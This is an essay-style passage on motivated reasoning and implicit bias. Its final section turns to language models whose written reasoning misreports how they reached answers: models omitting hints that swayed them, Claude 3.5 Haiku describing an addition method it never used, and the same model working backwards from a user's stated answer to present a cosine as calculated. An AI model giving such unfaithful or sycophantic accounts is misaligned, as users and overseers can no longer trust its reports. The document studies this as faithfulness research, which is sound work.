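However, Cunningham and de Quidt show that three different managers could make these choices. The first wants to hire men but obeys a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. The second also wants to hire men but cares what her choices reveal about her, to other people or to herself. Both may know what they want. The third has an unconscious association between men and competence, which she would like to discount but can't always detect. The association need not serve any aim of hers, so it may be a mechanism. The pattern is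 therefore good evidence that two influences conflict, but other tests have to establish whether the influence a manager disowns is a motive and whether she is aware of it.

Snyder's participants each made a single choice, so nobody could check whether any individual was inconsistent. Cunningham and de Quidt looked for inconsistent individuals in data from the economist Christine Exley, who had 86 people choose repeatedly between sure payments and gambles, where the money might go to them or to a charity. People tended to use risk as an excuse, accepting a gamble more willingly when they would get the money themselves than when the charity would.

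By Cunningham and de Quidt's measure, 44 of the 86 people (51 per cent) revealed an implicit preference for themselves at least once, and 33 of them did so at least twice. These figures are hard to interpret, because the experiment didn't include the choices that could have revealed implicit generosity. Some of the 44 may simply have been careless. The choices could reveal implicit attitudes to risk in both directions, and there 26 people leaned towards safety, 13 towards risk, and 8 towards each at different times. But the selfish pattern appeared in 18 per cent of the cases where it could have, compared with 10 and 5 per cent for the two patterns involving risk, so carelessness alone probably does not explain it. (The next section discusses a test that looks for implicit attitudes in how fast people respond.)

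### Different expectations without any wish

Many studies of motivated reasoning compare how people with opposing views respond to the same information. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment, for example, each found more fault with the study that contradicted their view. But people who want only the truth may also disagree in this way.

Suppose a news source reports that violent crime has risen. It is equally likely to be a source that is always right or one that is always wrong. Anna already thinks it 80 per cent likely that crime has risen, and Ben thinks it 20 per cent likely. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, Anna should put the probability that the source is reliable at

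(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives Ben 0.2. They now disagree about the source as well as about crime, and this can happen even if neither of them cares whether crime has risen or fallen.

Expectations might also explain Ditto and Lopez's results with the strips of paper. Imagine a woman who thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of an enzyme deficiency and takes the test to be right 90 per cent of the time. After a good result, her chance of having the deficiency is about 0.6 per cent, and she has little reason to test again. After a bad result, it is about 32 per cent, so she is still probably healthy and another test would be useful. She would therefore question bad news more than good news even if she had no feelings about either. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to make the bad result as easy to believe as the good one.

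*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) objects to two common experimental designs. In one, researchers give everyone the same description of a study but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, they give everyone the same information but vary which party is said to support it. Even though readers are assigned to the versions at random, a difference in their judgements need not come from a motive. Changing the conclusion also changes how plausible the reader finds it, and changing the party changes how far she trusts the endorsement. Either could affect her judgement even if she had no wish to reach a particular conclusion.

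The political scientist Andrew Little goes further in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). He argues that, under a natural way of modelling such motives, anyone whose beliefs they influence has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". This is an imaginary person with no such motive who starts with different beliefs but ends up with exactly the same beliefs as the motivated person, whatever information arrives.

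Caplin and Leahy's model of the patient with the blood test shows how a wish can have the same effect on a belief as a different starting estimate. The patient thought he had a 50 per cent chance of being ill before the test. His wish to be healthy lowered his estimate after it from 80 per cent to about 60, multiplying the odds of illness by exp(−1), or about 0.37. Now take a second man who doesn't mind either way but who thought, before an identical test, that he had only a 27 per cent chance of being ill. His odds were already 0.37 to 1, and the test result multiplies them by 4, which brings him to about 60 per cent too. Any further result would change both men's odds by the same factor, so no series of test results would tell them apart.

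A change in what the two men want would distinguish them. If doctors discovered an easy cure, the first man would no longer have a reason to hope he was well. The model predicts that his estimate would rise to 80 per cent, while the second man's would stay at 60. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that an experiment can settle the matter only by manipulating what people want to believe, but argues that researchers have yet to do this cleanly. This is difficult in politics because researchers can't randomly assign voters to a party and make them care about it.

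The objection shows that a large body of evidence is ambiguous, but political wishes may still have an effect. For example, past wishful thinking may have helped to form Anna's and Ben's expectations about crime.

### News from which nothing follows

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) found a way to keep differences in expectation from affecting the answer. In one question, he told Americans that there had been 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them to guess the figure for 2016. Each person had to give a number she thought equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than her guess or that it was lower. The message came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and she had to say how likely it was to have come from the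 reliable one.

Suppose Anna guesses 70 and Ben guesses 45. Anna has in effect said that the answer has a 50 per cent chance of being above 70, and Ben that it has a 50 per cent chance of being above 45. The calculation that gave 0.8 and 0.2 now gives 0.5 for both of them, whether the message is "greater" or "less". Neither message should affect their trust in the source, so if people trust welcome messages more, their different expectations about crime are not the reason.

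In Thaler's experiment, people put more trust in political messages that suited their party. He analysed answers on nine political topics from 897 people who preferred one party, and they thought such messages were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the reliable source than messages that did not suit their party (standard error 0.6 points). The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A replication with new participants a year later had the same result.

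The average rating was about 57 per cent, so a gap of 9 points means roughly 62 per cent for welcome messages and 53 per cent for unwelcome ones. The odds they gave that the source was reliable were therefore about 1.45 times as high after a welcome message. Participants were treating an uninformative message as if it were weak evidence.

Thaler considered several other explanations, including that people were cheering for their party instead of saying what they thought. Half the participants could revise their guess after the message, and they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Someone who had merely stated the party line the first time would have had no reason to move further towards it. Thaler also considered whether people had misunderstood how to give a middle guess, but the effect was similar among those whose guesses lay exactly halfway between their upper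 and lower limits.

Second thoughts are harder to rule out. A participant may make a hasty guess, think again when she sees the message, and arrive at a view closer to her party's. Thaler found that people spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), but these times don't show where their thoughts led. A message might also seem more believable because it resembles claims the person has often heard from her own side, which would be an effect of familiarity rather than a wish. Thaler's experiment is strong evidence that different expectations don't explain everything, and somewhat weaker evidence that the remaining cause is a motive.

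The test can also miss a motive. If a wish has already had its full effect on Anna's first guess, she will regard both messages as equally likely and appear unbiased. Thaler's method detects a wish only if it also affects how people judge the news when it arrives. He did find signs that wishes had affected people's first guesses. On political topics, but not on neutral ones, people trusted false messages, which took them further from the truth, 6 points more than true ones. We would expect this if the same wishes had helped produce their original mistakes.

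Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomise which party's endorsement of a real ballot proposition people see, and when they see it. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, the order of information makes no difference. If one fact triples the odds of a claim and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times as high either way. But if a voter learns that her party supports a proposal before she reads the arguments, she may want the arguments in its favour to be good. If she learns of the endorsement afterwards, she has already judged the arguments. An effect of order would therefore count against purely Bayesian reasoning, though it might have a cause other than a motive, such as better memory for whatever came last.

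### Paying people to be right

Paying people is another way to change what they want. In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)Information* (2023), Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 3,364 Americans in four experiments to judge whether political headlines were true, and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment made people more accurate and reduced the bias towards their own party by about 30 per cent, mainly because they became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other side. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, the participants became less accurate at judging which headlines were true.

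People were randomly assigned to be paid or not, so both groups began with the same mix of opinions, and they saw the same headlines. Different expectations therefore cannot explain why payment reduced the bias, though they may explain much of the 70 per cent that remained.

But payment might have worked in more than one way. Some people may have known the right answer all along and given the partisan one because they lost no money by it, in which case payment changed only what they said, not their beliefs. Others may have believed their first answers but taken more care when they had something to gain. A careless person can be biased without wanting a particular answer to be true, for example by accepting whatever sounds familiar, and will make fewer mistakes if she thinks for longer.

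*Bayesian or biased?* suggests that effort matters. The study compared people's political beliefs after new information with what an unbiased Bayesian would have concluded. If people used their intelligence mainly to defend what they wanted to believe, more analytical people should have been further from that standard. The study found little evidence of this, and more analytical people were generally closer to the standard. So if payment makes people think harder, it could reduce an error that no motive produced. Researchers can check for this by also paying for answers to equally difficult questions on which nobody has a political stake. If payment improves those answers just as much, it probably works by increasing effort.

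A bias that persists when people are paid for accuracy may still come from a motive, because the payment may be too small to outweigh it. Thaler paid all his participants according to their accuracy, with no unpaid group for comparison, and they were still biased. But his scoring rule hardly penalised a small bias. If a message is equally likely to be true or false, someone who puts the chance that it is true at 50 per cent can expect 75 points, and someone who puts it at 60 per cent can expect 74. A person might gladly give up one point to go on thinking well of her party, and she might not notice the loss. A larger penalty would be a better test, though some people might hold to a cherished belief even if the penalty were very large.

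Past rewards can also make a mechanism look like a motive. Cunningham describes experiments where an experimenter murmured "mm-hmm" whenever a speaker used a plural noun. Speakers came to use more plurals, apparently without realising why. Approval had shaped the habit, but they may not have been seeking approval when they spoke. If the experimenter had started rewarding singular nouns instead, their speech would probably have changed again, and an observer might have concluded that they had been seeking approval all along.

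The timing of the change can help here. Someone who uses plurals to win approval should stop as soon as she learns that they no longer win it, whereas a habit should take new experience to undo. This is why Bouton gave his rats no pellets while he tested whether they still pressed the lever. But a quick response to new information does not establish that a person was pursuing a goal, because even a flinch can depend partly on what she knows. Cunningham also describes a 1970 study of people who had learned to flinch at a bell because an electric shock usually followed. When the experimenter told them there would be no more shocks, they flinched much less, but they did not stop.

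## Implicit bias, blame and correction

The manager in Cunningham and de Quidt's example favoured women out of conviction and men because of some other influence, and no one could tell from her choices whether that influence was a motive. The same doubt arises about many people who reject a stereotype and still act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home. He may still distrust feedback from female colleagues and hire men over equally qualified women. Psychologists say that someone like Frank has an *implicit bias*, meaning that he acts on a prejudice or stereotype without intending to.

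Frank might be lying about his beliefs. If he is sincere, he can't tell us where his bias comes from, so psychologists have tried to detect such bias by measuring how fast people sort words.

### From response times to a score

Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. In a version about gender and careers, Frank sorts men's and women's names and words such as "salary" and "wedding" as fast as he can by pressing one of two keys. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) describes the usual sequence of seven blocks. Frank first practises sorting the names, then the words. He then sorts both together, using one key for men and careers and the other for women and families. After practising the names with the keys swapped, he sorts both together again, with women and careers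 on one key and men and families on the other. If he is slower in the second arrangement, researchers infer that he associates careers more with men than with women.

The usual score is

*D* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *S*

Here *M*₁ is his average time when men share a key with careers, *M*₂ is his average time when women do, and *S* is the standard deviation of all his times in both arrangements. If he averages 750 milliseconds in the first and 900 in the second, and *S* is 300, his score is 150/300, or 0.5. (In practice, researchers calculate *D* separately for a shorter and a longer pair of blocks and average the two.) Dividing by *S* keeps people whose times vary a lot from looking more biased than others. On the website where most people take the test, 0.5 counts as a moderate association.

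### How much a score reveals

If Frank took the test again next month, his score might be quite different. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) analysed data from 2,036 people who took a test about race twice, using statistical models to separate people's associations from their efforts to answer correctly. The estimates of effort were fairly stable between tests, but the estimates of associations were not. Either people's associations change with their circumstances, or they stay the same and the test measures them badly. Either way, a single score is a poor reason to call Frank biased, and *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* advises against using the test to label individuals.

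Estimates of how well the scores predict behaviour have also varied. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and bodily responses. Squaring that figure shows that the scores accounted for about 7.5 per cent of the variation in those measures. The much larger study by Axt and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.079 with 250 outcomes, or about 0.6 per cent of the variation. These outcomes were self-reports, on matters such as support for policies and past contact with a group, so they may not show how well the test predicts what people do. A version of the test that covers only the stigmatised group made better predictions.

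More recently, researchers who disagreed about such tests designed a study together. According to their paper, *On the relationship between indirect measures*, what people said about their racial attitudes predicted discrimination better than indirect measures did, and accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in discrimination. This would be surprising if discrimination came mostly from attitudes that people can't report. There was some evidence that the indirect measures worked better for people with less self-control or less desire to avoid prejudice, which would make sense if the tests detect a quick reaction that most people override.

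Replicability-Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the project included no critic trained in psychological measurement. It also argues that once researchers allow for measurement error, a single underlying attitude often explains people's self-reports and test scores as well as two attitudes do. If so, Frank's answers and response times may be imperfect measures of the same attitude, and there may be no separate implicit attitude.

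### Predicting one's own score

If Frank's bias were completely hidden from him, he should have trouble predicting his score. *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias* (Johnson 2023) discusses experiments by Adam Hahn and Bertram Gawronski in which people predicted their test results in advance by looking at the pictures from the test and attending to their gut reactions. Their predictions seemed fairly accurate, and Hahn and Gawronski concluded that it is a mistake to describe implicit biases as attitudes people cannot report.

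Gabbrielle Johnson compares this debate with one about unconscious perception. Brain damage had left a patient known as P.S. apparently unaware of things on her left. Researchers showed her drawings of two houses, one with flames on its left side. She said the houses were the same, but when asked which she would rather live in, she chose the one without flames on 9 out of 11 trials. She may have perceived the fire unconsciously, but Johnson explains that she may instead have been dimly aware of something and not confident enough to report a difference. Frank might likewise feel a slight unease about a woman's application and not be sure enough to call it a bias. Unlike P.S., he also has a reason to keep quiet, because people might think worse of him if he admitted it.

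The same problem makes successful predictions hard to interpret. Hahn and Gawronski told people that their first reactions might differ from their considered opinions, which may have made them more willing to predict a bias. If 80 out of 100 people score as biased and all 100 predict that they will, 80 will be right even if none has any insight into their own mind.

*Awareness and Calibration* reduces this problem by comparing each person's predictions with her own scores on several tests. Raising all her predictions by the same amount doesn't improve the match. For tests about baked goods, the average correlation was 0.41 and the median 0.59. But people know which cakes they like and could have predicted their scores from that. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* raises a similar difficulty about gender, because anyone who knows the common stereotypes can predict which pairings will be faster.

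Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, therefore gave people new attitudes. In four studies with 4,448 participants, they tried to shift people's implicit attitudes in one direction and their explicit attitudes in the other. If people can introspect on their implicit attitudes, they should still have predicted their scores on the implicit measure correctly. But their predictions were either unrelated to their scores or accurate only when their two attitudes agreed. Kurdi and colleagues concluded that people probably infer their scores from their explicit attitudes, much as Nisbett and Bellows's readers seem to have inferred what had influenced them.

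These results support the philosopher Jules Holroyd's view that people learn about their implicit attitudes by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that nobody can observe a test performance that hasn't happened yet. But Frank could predict his performance from his past behaviour, as he might predict that he will be nervous at the dentist.

Johnson points out that even if people notice their gut reactions, they may be unaware of what produces them. Frank may be able to tell that he feels lukewarm about an application without being able to observe how the applicant's being a woman led to that feeling, just as the man at the stereoscope cannot observe what makes a surface look near.

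### Association, attitude or motive

Frank's bias may be no more than an association. Johnson describes a model by Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen in which seeing an elderly person activates ideas such as "wise", "frail" and "forgetful". If these are unpleasant on balance, they produce a negative feeling. No step in this process represents the claim that old people are worse than young ones, so Johnson thinks such a bias would resemble the assumptions built into the visual system. If Frank's bias works like this, it should depend on which things he has often seen together and on what is in front of him, and arguments should have little direct effect on it.

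He may instead have an attitude towards women that he doesn't acknowledge. *Understanding implicit bias* (2022) describes a view on which an attitude is a set of dispositions belonging to the whole person. On this view, Frank's attitude falls between believing in equality and not believing in it. We would then expect the bias to appear in many things he does, including whose advice he takes and whose success surprises him. Good evidence about women's work should also weaken it.

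One person might believe both that women are equally capable and that they are not, without noticing the contradiction. Drayson's *The fragmented mind* discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that a certain street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the contradiction because he relied on different beliefs in different situations. Frank might similarly rely on one belief when someone asks his opinion and on another when he skims a pile of applications.

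Or Frank may have a motive that he disowns. Perhaps he wants to keep working with men like himself, and so finds fault with women's applications. If so, his bias should be weaker when he is hiring for an office he will never visit, and stronger when he has a respectable excuse. It should also persist when he loses a particular justification, since he could redefine the job to fit the man.

Response times are poor evidence for a motive of this kind, because Frank gains nothing by being slow to sort "salary" with women's names. They are much better evidence for an association or an attitude. They may not even show that he thinks less of women, since someone who deplores the fact that men have held most senior jobs may still associate men with careers.

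Whether the bias belongs to Frank depends on whether we require introspection or only an influence on behaviour, as Drayson explains in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction* (2024). Two people could therefore agree about everything Frank does and every process in his brain, and still disagree about whether the bias is his. Whichever criterion we choose, we still need experiments to find out how the bias will respond to evidence or incentives.

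Some philosophers have argued that if reasoning can change a bias, the bias cannot be an association. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, finds this argument faulty and thinks implicit bias does seem to be associative, although people may be able to influence it by reflecting. Hearing an argument that women make good managers also makes people think about women and management together, which might strengthen the association between them even if the reasoning had no effect.

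### Is Frank to blame?

Suppose Frank rejects a well-qualified woman partly because of her sex, without knowing it. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argued that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that make it right or wrong. Frank knows that he is rejecting an applicant, but not that her sex affected his decision. He therefore has no chance to weigh that fact against his belief in equality, so Levy would not hold him directly responsible for discriminating.

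This seems fair if the cause is an association he never chose. It seems less fair if he has a hidden motive, because the candidate who disparaged her rival's paper was also unaware of how her wish was influencing her, and many people would still blame her. Levy's view does allow indirect responsibility. If Frank had earlier ignored a warning about his decisions, for example, we could blame him for that.

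Angela Smith, in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), denies that responsibility requires awareness or choice. She gives the example of someone who forgets a close friend's birthday without deciding to. The friend may reasonably feel hurt, because forgetting can reflect how little someone cares. Smith holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about what matters, and that others can ask them to defend or abandon those judgements.

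On Smith's view, whether Frank is answerable depends on what kind of bias he has. If he takes women less seriously, or wants to keep them out, his decision expresses an evaluation, and he can be asked to justify it. If he has only an association, asking him to justify it may make no more sense than asking the man at the stereoscope to justify seeing depth. An unacknowledged attitude is still a hard case, because Frank's sincere belief in equality is an evaluation too. Smith can say that Frank is responsible for both, but then we can't infer from the rejection alone that Frank cares little about treating women fairly.

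In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* (2012), Holroyd argued that being unable to control a bias directly does not excuse a person who could have influenced it, or its effects, indirectly. A driver who knows she has a blind spot is at fault if she changes lanes without turning her head, even though she can't see the car beside her. Frank may likewise be at fault if he knows that his department has repeatedly rejected better-qualified women and does nothing about it.

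Holroyd's approach is useful because we often can't tell which kind of bias someone has, but we can still ask what Frank knew and which precautions he could have taken. Knowing vaguely that many people are biased gives him some reason to be careful, but a record of his own decisions gives him a much stronger one. The precaution also has to work. If his employer offered only a training course that would have changed nothing, he may deserve criticism for not caring enough to attend, but not for the decisions that followed.

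### Changing the decision or the person

The table gives the likely effects of three ways of correcting Frank's decisions.

| What the employer does | If Frank has an association | If he has an unacknowledged attitude | If he has a disowned motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides applicants' names and sex | The bias has nothing to act on. | The bias has nothing to act on. | It works unless he looks for other clues. |
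| Shows him that women do the job equally well | It has little direct effect. | The bias should weaken. | He may find another objection. |
| Pays him according to how well his recruits perform | It helps only if taking more care helps. | It may not help, since he expects men to perform better. | It helps if the money matters more to him than the motive. |

Hiding names works for all three because it removes information the bias depends on, however Frank would have used it. But an application may contain other clues to the applicant's sex, such as membership of a women's football team, and Frank will learn it at the interview anyway. An employer can also exclude a group without knowing who belongs to it. Johnson imagines a social media company that hires only frequent users of its platform, which no elderly people use. Hiding applicants' ages would make no difference, because the company is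 not responding to age.

Frank's employer could test whether he responds to an applicant's sex itself by giving him and similar managers the same application, sometimes with a man's name and sometimes with a woman's. Suppose it averages 7.0 points out of 10 with a man's name and 6.4 with a woman's. The employer could then add 0.6 points to women's scores without knowing why they were lower. This would correct the average, but it would help some women too much and others too little. If the managers had a hidden motive, they might respond to the correction by marking women even lower.

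Telling Frank about his own record is different from telling him how well women perform. If he has only an association, he may still feel lukewarm about women's applications after learning his record, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after someone measures them. He doesn't have to follow the feeling, any more than someone who has measured the lines has to say that one is longer. But he faces the difficulty Cunningham described, because he can't tell how much of the feeling to disregard in a particular case.

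Many researchers have tried to change the bias itself. In 2019 Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and their colleagues published a meta-analysis of 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures they reviewed could change scores on implicit measures, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Most studies looked only for short-term changes after a single session. The effects on behaviour were generally trivial, and changes in the scores did not explain them.

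This is discouraging for efforts to reduce discrimination by retraining people's associations, but it doesn't prove that associations have no effect. Suppose the correlation of 0.274 from 2009 arose entirely because associations affect behaviour. Shifting the scores by 0.3 standard deviations should then shift behaviour by about 0.3 × 0.274, or 0.08 standard deviations. A study would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. With the later correlation of 0.079, the expected change would be only about 0.02 standard deviations. Even if associations cause some discrimination, an employer can probably achieve more by changing what Frank sees when he decides.

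## Computations that language models cannot report

Nobody can record everything that happens in Frank's brain while he reads an application, so psychologists have to infer from his behavior what influenced him. Researchers with full access to a language model can record every number in its computation, change some of them and run the model again. This lets them compare a model's explanation of an answer with the process that produced it, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their shoppers.

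### Why a chain of thought is not a record

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, it computes long lists of numbers called activations and revises them in a series of layers. It uses the activations from the last layer to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. For example, "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is". A program picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the longer text.

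Many models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model produces this text one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in the process copies its calculations into the words. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) points out that each pass through a model involves billions of computations but yields a single token.

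A chain of thought can still help cause the answer, because the model takes it as input when it produces later tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model may write that the third side is 13 cm and then add the three lengths, much as a person uses paper for long division. But models sometimes write that the third side is 16 and then add 13 without mentioning the correction. In those cases, the model must have done some of the work outside the written steps.

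Baherwani and colleagues looked for computation that models don't write out by having 13 models answer questions without a chain of thought. In some trials they put a string of irrelevant tokens, such as a list of animals, between the question and the answer. The string was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them. It still raised some models' accuracy by as much as 13 percentage points. The extra tokens may have let the models do more computation before answering. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one test the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while it processed the irrelevant tokens.

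*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but not to list every internal step.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, treating the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, having in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

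When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model hadn't used it. As Barez and colleagues put it, the explanation leaves out the memorised shortcuts completely.

The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened whatever internal calculations produced correct sums, but the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one. Someone who had never examined the model would have guessed the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's party guest also relied on a theory of what usually causes such an outcome.

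To check their account, the researchers changed parts of the calculation. In one test, the model was using the same memorised sum, 6 plus 9, to work out a year in a citation. When they replaced it with 9 plus 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as they had predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a similar test that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represents Texas on the way to answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

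Šekrst and Geld also point out a limit of this method. The researchers found the parts by training a second, more readable network to imitate the first, so their map describes the imitation and may not match the original model. The changed answers in the tests came from the original model, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

Nothing in the arithmetic case suggests a motive. The model got the sum right, and describing a method it didn't use would serve no aim that we know of.

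### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a calculation is laborious, so most studies of faithfulness use a simpler method that dates from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always in the same position, then asked a new question. The models often chose that position again. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but their explanations never mentioned the order of the options. The models justified whichever answer they had picked, as the shoppers did with the stockings on the right.

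Later studies usually insert an explicit hint. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with an added remark, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B, when B is wrong. She keeps only the cases in which the model's answer changes to B. The faithfulness rate is then

rate = (changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39 per cent. Both models write long chains of thought before answering. Models that don't probably mention hints less often, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason mention such cues much more often than other models. Young tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions and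 found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

The hint may not have caused all of the changed answers, just as some of Nisbett and Wilson's students would have said "Tide" without the cue. If any irrelevant remark would have made the model switch to B, an explanation that leaves out the hint is right.

The rate also depends on the method used to judge whether an explanation mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. A search for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4 per cent. When a panel of three language models also checked the explanations the search missed, the rate rose to 82.6 per cent. A single model, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 per cent.

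These methods measure different things. A model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason, for example by writing "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out" and then giving unrelated reasons for B. The methods' results differed most for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3 per cent and the single judge 53.9. The models' rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other. We therefore can't conclude from Chen's 39 per cent and Young's higher figures that newer models are more faithful.

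A still stricter measure counts only chains of thought that state the decision to follow a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applies it to 15 models that tailored their answers to someone's preference. In 12 of them, the chain of thought stated this decision more often when the user had implied the preference than when a tool had returned it explicitly. So a rate measured with hints in the user's message may be too high for a model that gets much of its information from tools.

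Even a model's explicit statement about a hint might not describe what the hint did inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares mentions of a hint with an internal measure of its effect and finds almost no correlation (0.006). But the comparison covers only 30 chains of thought, and the hint changed the answer in only nine of them, so the paper rightly treats the question as unresolved.

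### Why an omission is not evidence of a motive

A model that leaves out a hint that influenced its answer has given an incomplete explanation, but the omission alone does not show that it left the hint out on purpose. The model may have no more access to the hint's influence than to its method of addition. It may have access to the influence but not have learned to write about it. Or it may have a goal that mentioning the hint would hinder. The model would give the same explanation in all three cases.

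Training can lead a model to use information without mentioning it, even when the model has no motive to hide it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers in a setting where hints made the reward easier to get. The models came to rely on the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. If the reward depended only on the answer, describing how they reached it would not have increased the reward.

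In Young's data, words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, including harmless steps, so this gap alone does not establish Young's suggestion that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. To show suppression, we would need evidence that answers leave out hints more often than other equally important steps.

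Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. According to Young, it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If it were omitting hints to avoid looking bad, we might expect it to omit the harmful ones more often, because they are more embarrassing. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning and so needs some discussion, whereas a helpful one fits in without comment.

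In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku did fit its reasoning to a conclusion. It had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then gave 0.8 as the cosine as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written steps changed to lead to the new one.

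The researchers called this motivated reasoning, and it does have one mark of a goal, since the model found the step that would lead to a given end. But they could not trace why it relied on the user's answer in the first place. Training may have left it with a habit of agreeing with users, and a habit can shape reasoning without being a desire for anything. To distinguish the two, we would have to change what agreement achieves and see whether the model still agrees. (The next section turns to models that researchers have trained to have a goal.)

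### Noticing an injected concept

Models may still have access to their own states despite these failures, but an accurate report is not enough to show that they do. A model may correctly write that it is a neural network only because it learned this from its training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, it must represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than merely being inclined to produce a certain word.

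Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, met the difficulty of knowing what state a model is in by creating the state himself. To get a pattern for the concept of dust, he recorded a model's activations when he asked it about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words:

*v*(dust) = *a*(dust) − average of *a*(other words)

A researcher told a language model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added a pattern representing a concept to them, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, and then name the concept.

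Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he used the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting the patterns did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its successes. These results are good evidence that its reports sometimes depend on its internal state. Lindsey grants that the evidence for his fourth condition is only indirect.

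Most attempts failed, and some of the failures resemble those of people. After Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the concept had influenced what it wrote even though it reported no influence. When he did not explain the set-up and just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He also warns that the model may have invented details in its successful reports, such as a thought seeming "overly intense".

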